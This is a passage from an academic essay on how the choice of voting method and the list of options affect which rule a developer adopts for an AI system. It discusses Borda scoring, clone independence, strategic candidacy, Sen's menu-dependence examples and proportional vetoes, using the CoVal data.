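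The proof also explains Borda's exact weights. Suppose a third of raters hold each of the rankings ABC, CAB and BCA. If a method that treats all voters alike and all options alike put A above B, it would also have to put B above C and C above A, which no ranking can do. So all three must tie. Two-thirds of these raters put A one place above B, and one-third put B two places above A. By modified independence, A and B must tie in every profile with the same gaps, so a two-place preference must count exactly twice as much as a one-place preference. This weight follows from that symmetry, and nobody has measured whether the smaller group really cares twice as much.

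Of the original hundred raters, sixty put A one place above B, which gives A 60 points. Another 35 put B two places above A and five put it one place above, which gives B 75. B leads only because those 35 raters put C between B and A.

### What the inference assumes about the pool

Exchangeability fails once the developer has read the options. If someone ranks B′, the clumsy copy of B, between B and A, that is no evidence of how strongly they prefer B to A, but Borda still adds a point to B's lead over A.

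Maskin replies that if people choose the voting method long before they know what the options will be, they can't tell the options apart, so exchangeability holds at that point. But a developer who later learns that two responses are near-copies would have to ignore that knowledge when counting the votes. That seems hard to justify, since the inference was meant to use all the available evidence about what people want.

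A comparison pool makes this worse. Maskin's framework counts each option once, but in a pool, ten paraphrases of C between A and B count ten times, although they reveal no more than one would. The share of the pool that a rater places between two responses measures how far apart they are in percentiles of that pool. It measures strength of preference only if the pool contains a reasonable spread of distinct answers.

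Maskin also argues that modified independence prevents spoilers, but he defines a spoiler narrowly. In his framework the list of candidates is fixed, and a candidate who doesn't run counts as ranked last by everyone. A spoiler is a candidate who changes the result by moving from the bottom of everyone's ranking to the top of some. Rule C also enters the middle of 35 rankings, so modified independence allows it to change the winner.

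If the developer withdraws C and treats it as everyone's last choice, the extra place in those 35 rankings disappears, and A beats B by 160 points to 140. Yet the 35 raters feel as strongly as before. Someone who supports Borda because it detects strong feelings should therefore keep the evidence of those feelings and leave B as the winner, as contraction consistency requires. Maskin's argument supports letting a new option change the result, but not recalculating the scores when an old option is withdrawn.

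### Power over the list

Another objection to letting a losing option change the winner is that it gives some control to whoever chooses the options, whether that is the developer's staff or anyone who can submit a proposal. They can pick between outcomes by adding or removing losing options, without persuading anybody. If the decision is supposed to belong to the people consulted, the method should not allow this.

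Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, showed how hard it is to prevent. They consider three or more candidates who can stand or withdraw, and a procedure that picks one winner using only the voters' rankings of those who stand. The procedure is *unanimous* if a candidate whom every voter puts first, among those standing, always wins. It is *candidate stable* if the withdrawal of one losing candidate $a$ from the full list $S$ never changes the winner:

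$$a \neq C(S) \;\Rightarrow\; C(S \setminus \{a\}) = C(S)$$

A procedure that is unanimous and candidate stable for every possible set of rankings is provably dictatorial, meaning that one voter's favourite always wins, both from the full list and when any one candidate is missing.

Candidate stability is only a small part of contraction consistency, because it restricts only choices from the full list and from lists with one candidate missing. Choices from shorter lists can follow any pattern, so they may not fit a fixed ranking, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly. The proof in Dutta and colleagues' 1998 draft starts with profiles in which every voter ranks the same three candidates above the rest. It shows that choices among those three must follow a ranking, uses Arrow's theorem to find a dictator for those profiles, and then shows that the same voter must be the dictator for all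 others.

The draft also gives an example in which three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab. They first choose between a and b, and the winner then faces c. Voters who look ahead see that a would lose to c, while b would beat c. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between c and b, and b wins. If c withdraws, a beats b, so a candidate c who prefers a to b can get a elected by withdrawing.

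Strategic entry can produce a winner that every voter likes less than an option nobody put forward. In another example from the draft, three voters rank four candidates, from best to worst, as cdab, dabc and bcda, so all three prefer d to a. Suppose they vote first between c and a, then between the winner and b, and finally between that winner and d, if d stands. Voters who look ahead elect a if d stays out and c if d stands, so d stays out if it prefers a to c. The same could happen in a consultation if someone withheld a popular rule for fear that proposing it would help a rule they thought worse.

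The theorem leaves several ways out, each with a cost.

- It covers procedures that use only rankings of the remaining options. A developer who keeps the original Borda scores after a withdrawal avoids it, but whoever drew up the original list then has lasting influence over the scores. Average ratings avoid it too, provided that people don't rescale them.
- It allows every possible set of rankings. If preferences always produced a Condorcet winner, choosing that option would be candidate stable.
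- It concerns a single winner chosen without randomness. Eraslan and McLennan, in *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, extend the framework to procedures that can select several candidates.
- It shows that a loser's withdrawal must sometimes change the winner, but not how often, or whether anyone could predict it.

Considering only withdrawals that the candidate would want doesn't help much. If the candidates don't vote and each ranks itself first, a unanimous procedure under which no candidate gains by leaving must still be dictatorial. If some candidates also vote, non-dictatorial procedures of this kind exist, but Dutta and colleagues left a full description of them to later work. Public consultations are closer to this second case, since the people who propose rules often vote on them too.

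Someone always has power over the list. Even under a perfectly contraction-consistent method, the developer can withdraw the winner or refuse to list a popular rule. But those moves are easier to see than adding an unpopular rule that changes the result. People know whom to ask when the winning rule disappears, while few people will suspect that a rule that finished last decided the outcome.

Complete protection is impossible under the theorem's assumptions, so the control argument is best used to set priorities. Clone independence comes first, because anyone can write unlimited paraphrases. Stability for winners comes next, although it sometimes requires ties. Fixing the list of options before anyone sees the votes protects against much of the remaining manipulation, at least by people who can't guess the result.

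### Whether a group's choices must fit together

Some people think inconsistent choices are a fault in themselves. One version of this argument is that others can exploit whoever makes them. A developer who follows every new majority around a cycle pays for training and testing at each step and ends up back at the start. Recalculated Borda scores can produce a shorter loop. With the original hundred raters, someone who can list and withdraw C at will can move the developer back and forth between A and B as often as they like.

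The other version concerns justification. If the developer tells users that B is better than A, it should be able to say why, and that reason should still hold if a third rule is removed from the list.

The economist James Buchanan rejected this view in 1954. He argued that rationality is a standard for individuals, and that applying it to a group treats the group as a being with its own purposes. When majorities reject A for C and later C for B, different people make up each majority, and none of them has contradicted themselves. Buchanan even saw shifting majorities as an advantage, since they give today's losers a chance to win later.

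His point about groups seems right, but a deployed model differs from a parliament because the developer is an agent, even if the public is not, and gives everyone the same system. Users have to plan around what that system does, and they can't appeal to the majority that happened to form on an earlier list of options.

Still, this reply supports only some of the consistency conditions. It requires that the rules in force at any one time don't contradict each other and don't change back and forth without good reason. Neither requirement concerns what the developer would have picked from a list of options it never faced. A developer can also stop an expensive cycle of rule changes without having a complete ranking, for example by refusing to bring back a rule it has replaced unless there are new votes or new evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*,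 make a similar point about individual agents. They deny that rationality requires the global coherence of expected utility theory, in which one numerical scale covers every choice, and suggest building AI systems whose preferences are coherent only locally.

### When the list changes what an option means

Sen argued in 1993 that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent by looking only at the choices. Suppose a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. This breaks contraction consistency, because the guest would pick an apple from the larger set of options but refuses the same apple from the smaller one. Yet the behaviour makes sense, since taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

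In another of Sen's examples, the chooser learns something from the list of options. You accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if the same person offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you go home. Even though you never wanted the cocaine, being offered it changes your view of your host.

The same could happen in a consultation on rules for an AI system. Suppose people choose between two rules, one letting the model remember earlier conversations and the other making it forget them. Most choose remembering because it's convenient. The developer then adds a third rule, which lets the model remember conversations and the company sell what it learns from them to advertisers. Hardly anyone votes for the third rule, but a majority reasonably switches to forgetting because people now know that the company is considering such sales.

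Describing the options more fully can make an apparent violation of contraction consistency disappear. "Remembering, by a company that may sell the data" is a different option from "remembering", so people who treat them differently may not be inconsistent. But including the whole list in each option's description would explain away any inconsistency. To keep the condition meaningful, a developer who redescribes an option should have to name what people learned and why it matters to them, and should be able to check this by telling another group the same fact without adding the option.

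Sen's argument can therefore justify a change of winner only when people change their votes. When C is removed from the original list and the recalculated Borda scores switch the winner from B to A, no rater has learned anything or voted differently. The switch comes entirely from the scoring method. A developer who wants to defend it needs a different argument, and the argument from strength of preference favours keeping B.

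### Consent and vetoes

So far, the task has been to find the best option. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask instead which options society should permit. Each person says how much they value every option and which ones they find acceptable. The method may then approve all, some or none of the options, and someone else chooses among those approved.

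The simplest method is to accept every option that meets a threshold of approval, such as at least half the people. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others, treat people alike, treat equally valued options alike, and never reject a previously accepted option because another person now approves of it. Adding or removing other options therefore doesn't change whether an option is accepted. But a threshold can let a narrow majority impose something that a large minority finds intolerable.

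To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt the economist Hervé Moulin's idea of a proportional veto. Let $G$ be a group of people out of $n$ who all disapprove of option $x$, and let $\mu$ be the share of options that every member of $G$ prefers to $x$. The group can block $x$ if

$$\mu > 1 - \frac{|G|}{n}$$

If 30 people out of 100 all prefer more than 70% of the listed options to a given option, they can block it. Whether they can do so therefore depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the 30 rank rule X last of four. They prefer 75% of the options to X, so they can block it. If the developer withdraws one of the other rules, the share falls to 67% and they can no longer block X. Someone who wants X could also add a clumsy copy of it that the 30 like even less. The 30 would then prefer three of the five options to X, or 60%, so they could block the copy but not X.

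A second version compares the size of the group with the number of approvers instead of the total number of people, which makes it easier to block options that few people approve of. If the other 70 people approve of X, the 30 can still block it after one clumsy copy appears, but not after two. Whoever counts the options can therefore still affect the result, unless the developer merges near-copies before calculating the shares.

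In tests on the CoVal data, the majority threshold and the proportional veto blocked different responses. In 50 of 319 cases, the majority threshold allowed at least one response that the proportional veto would have blocked. In 52, the proportional veto allowed a response that fewer than half the raters approved of. The second version of the veto avoided both problems. Flagging a response as unacceptable was optional, so even a response that nobody flagged may not have had everyone's consent.

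Dong and colleagues add a third reason for withholding consent, the presence of a clearly better option. If everyone approves of Y, society shouldn't permit X when five people in a hundred object to it. Whether X is acceptable then depends once again on the list of options, because X passes only when Y is absent. This can be defended even though X itself hasn't changed, since the five objectors had to put up with X only while there was no option that everyone could accept.

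That kind of dependence is much less troubling than a spoiler. Everyone approves of Y, the option that pushes X out, and X returns if the developer withdraws Y. The dependence is also compatible with contraction consistency, since an option that passes on a long list still passes on a shorter one. This no longer holds if a bare majority is enough to make one option clearly better than another, because majorities can cycle.

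Consent can also leave the final decision open, because several options may pass. The same questions about entry and withdrawal then apply to whatever method picks one of them.

### Agreeing on norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether developers should combine preferences at all. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. They cover many topics and describe their arguments as relatively brief, so their work is more a research agenda than a finished method.

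On this view, the developer would ask people to judge the three rules by how an assistant should treat a user who asks about universal basic income, rather than by which answer they like best. Someone might enjoy an answer that takes their side and still think that an assistant used by millions shouldn't give it. A rule that meets the agreed standard still meets it when a rival rule is added or withdrawn, so these changes don't matter at this stage.

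Consistency conditions matter again for two reasons. First, more than one rule may meet the standard, as A and B both might. Second, people's willingness to agree depends on the alternatives. A compromise that seems fair when the only alternative is worse may seem unfair once someone proposes a better option. If stakeholders reopen the negotiation for that reason, the list of options has affected the result in the same way as the unanimously approved option Y did.

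Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect many AI systems with different norms, which would make some choices unnecessary. A debate tutor could follow rule B while a news assistant followed rule A, so the 40 raters who prefer B would have a system that follows it. Having different norms wouldn't work for rules that protect other people, because anyone who wanted dangerous help could pick the system with the weakest rule.

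### Copies, rejected options, contenders and withdrawals

The arguments support the following conditions.

| Reason for consistency | Condition it supports | Can a new option that loses change the winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding accidents | The pool's mix makes no difference | Yes, through people's opinions of it |
| Strength of preference | Modified independence, with old evidence kept after a withdrawal | Yes |
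| Control | Candidate stability, or failing that clone independence and stability for winners | No |
| Coherence | Contraction consistency across the lists that the developer really faces | No |
| Information | Contraction consistency while options keep their meaning | Only if people learn something from it |
| Consent | A fixed approval threshold, or vetoes based on distinct options | Not under a threshold |
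| Norms for a role | A fixed standard for every option | Not when deciding what meets the standard |

Exact copies of an option are the easiest case, because none of these arguments supports giving them any weight. Even Maskin's doesn't, although his formal condition permits counting copies. A developer therefore has no good reason to do without clone independence.

**An option that everyone rejects** can be harmless or harmful, depending on where people rank it. If every rater puts it last, the Borda order of the other options stays the same because they all gain equally. If every rater puts it just below B, as with B′, the Borda winner can switch from A to B. The developer should not accept that switch if people's rankings of the original options haven't changed. When there is a Condorcet winner, a method that picks it avoids the switch, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers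 A to B′. If the rejected option has changed how people rank the original options, as in the advertising example, the developer should find out what people learned from it before deciding which votes to use.

The arguments support different choices when the added rule is a real contender. Suppose the list contains only A and B, and A wins by 60 to 40. Rule C is then added, and 45 of the 100 raters prefer it to A. B now wins under Borda. Someone who worries about control will want to keep A, which still beats both rivals head to head. Someone who trusts Maskin's inference will accept B, because 35 raters have now shown that they would take even C over A.

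To investigate this disagreement, the developer can ask those 35 raters how bad they would find A. If most say they could easily accept A, C's position was misleading and the case for B is weak. If they find A unacceptable, the developer has a reason to reconsider A that doesn't depend on C being on the list. Raters may exaggerate, as Maskin warns, so it helps to ask before they know their answers could decide the result.

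When the majorities form a cycle, no option beats every rival. The developer can use a method that meets stability for winners, accept that it may select several options, and break the tie by a standard announced in advance, such as keeping the current rule.

When an option is **withdrawn**, the reason matters. If C leaves because its author lost interest, people's opinions of A and B should stand, and so should the choice between them. In the original example, the developer dropped C because its lawyers objected to a model that takes sides on public policy. The same objection may apply to B, which says which way the evidence points. The developer should then tell raters about the legal problem and ask them again about A and B, rather than let a recalculated score decide.

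If the developer withdraws the winner but a clone of it remains, clone independence makes the clone win. This is sensible if the developer withdrew the winner for its wording, but not if it withdrew the winner as unsafe, because the clone is probably unsafe too. In that case, the developer should check every version against the safety standard before counting any votes.
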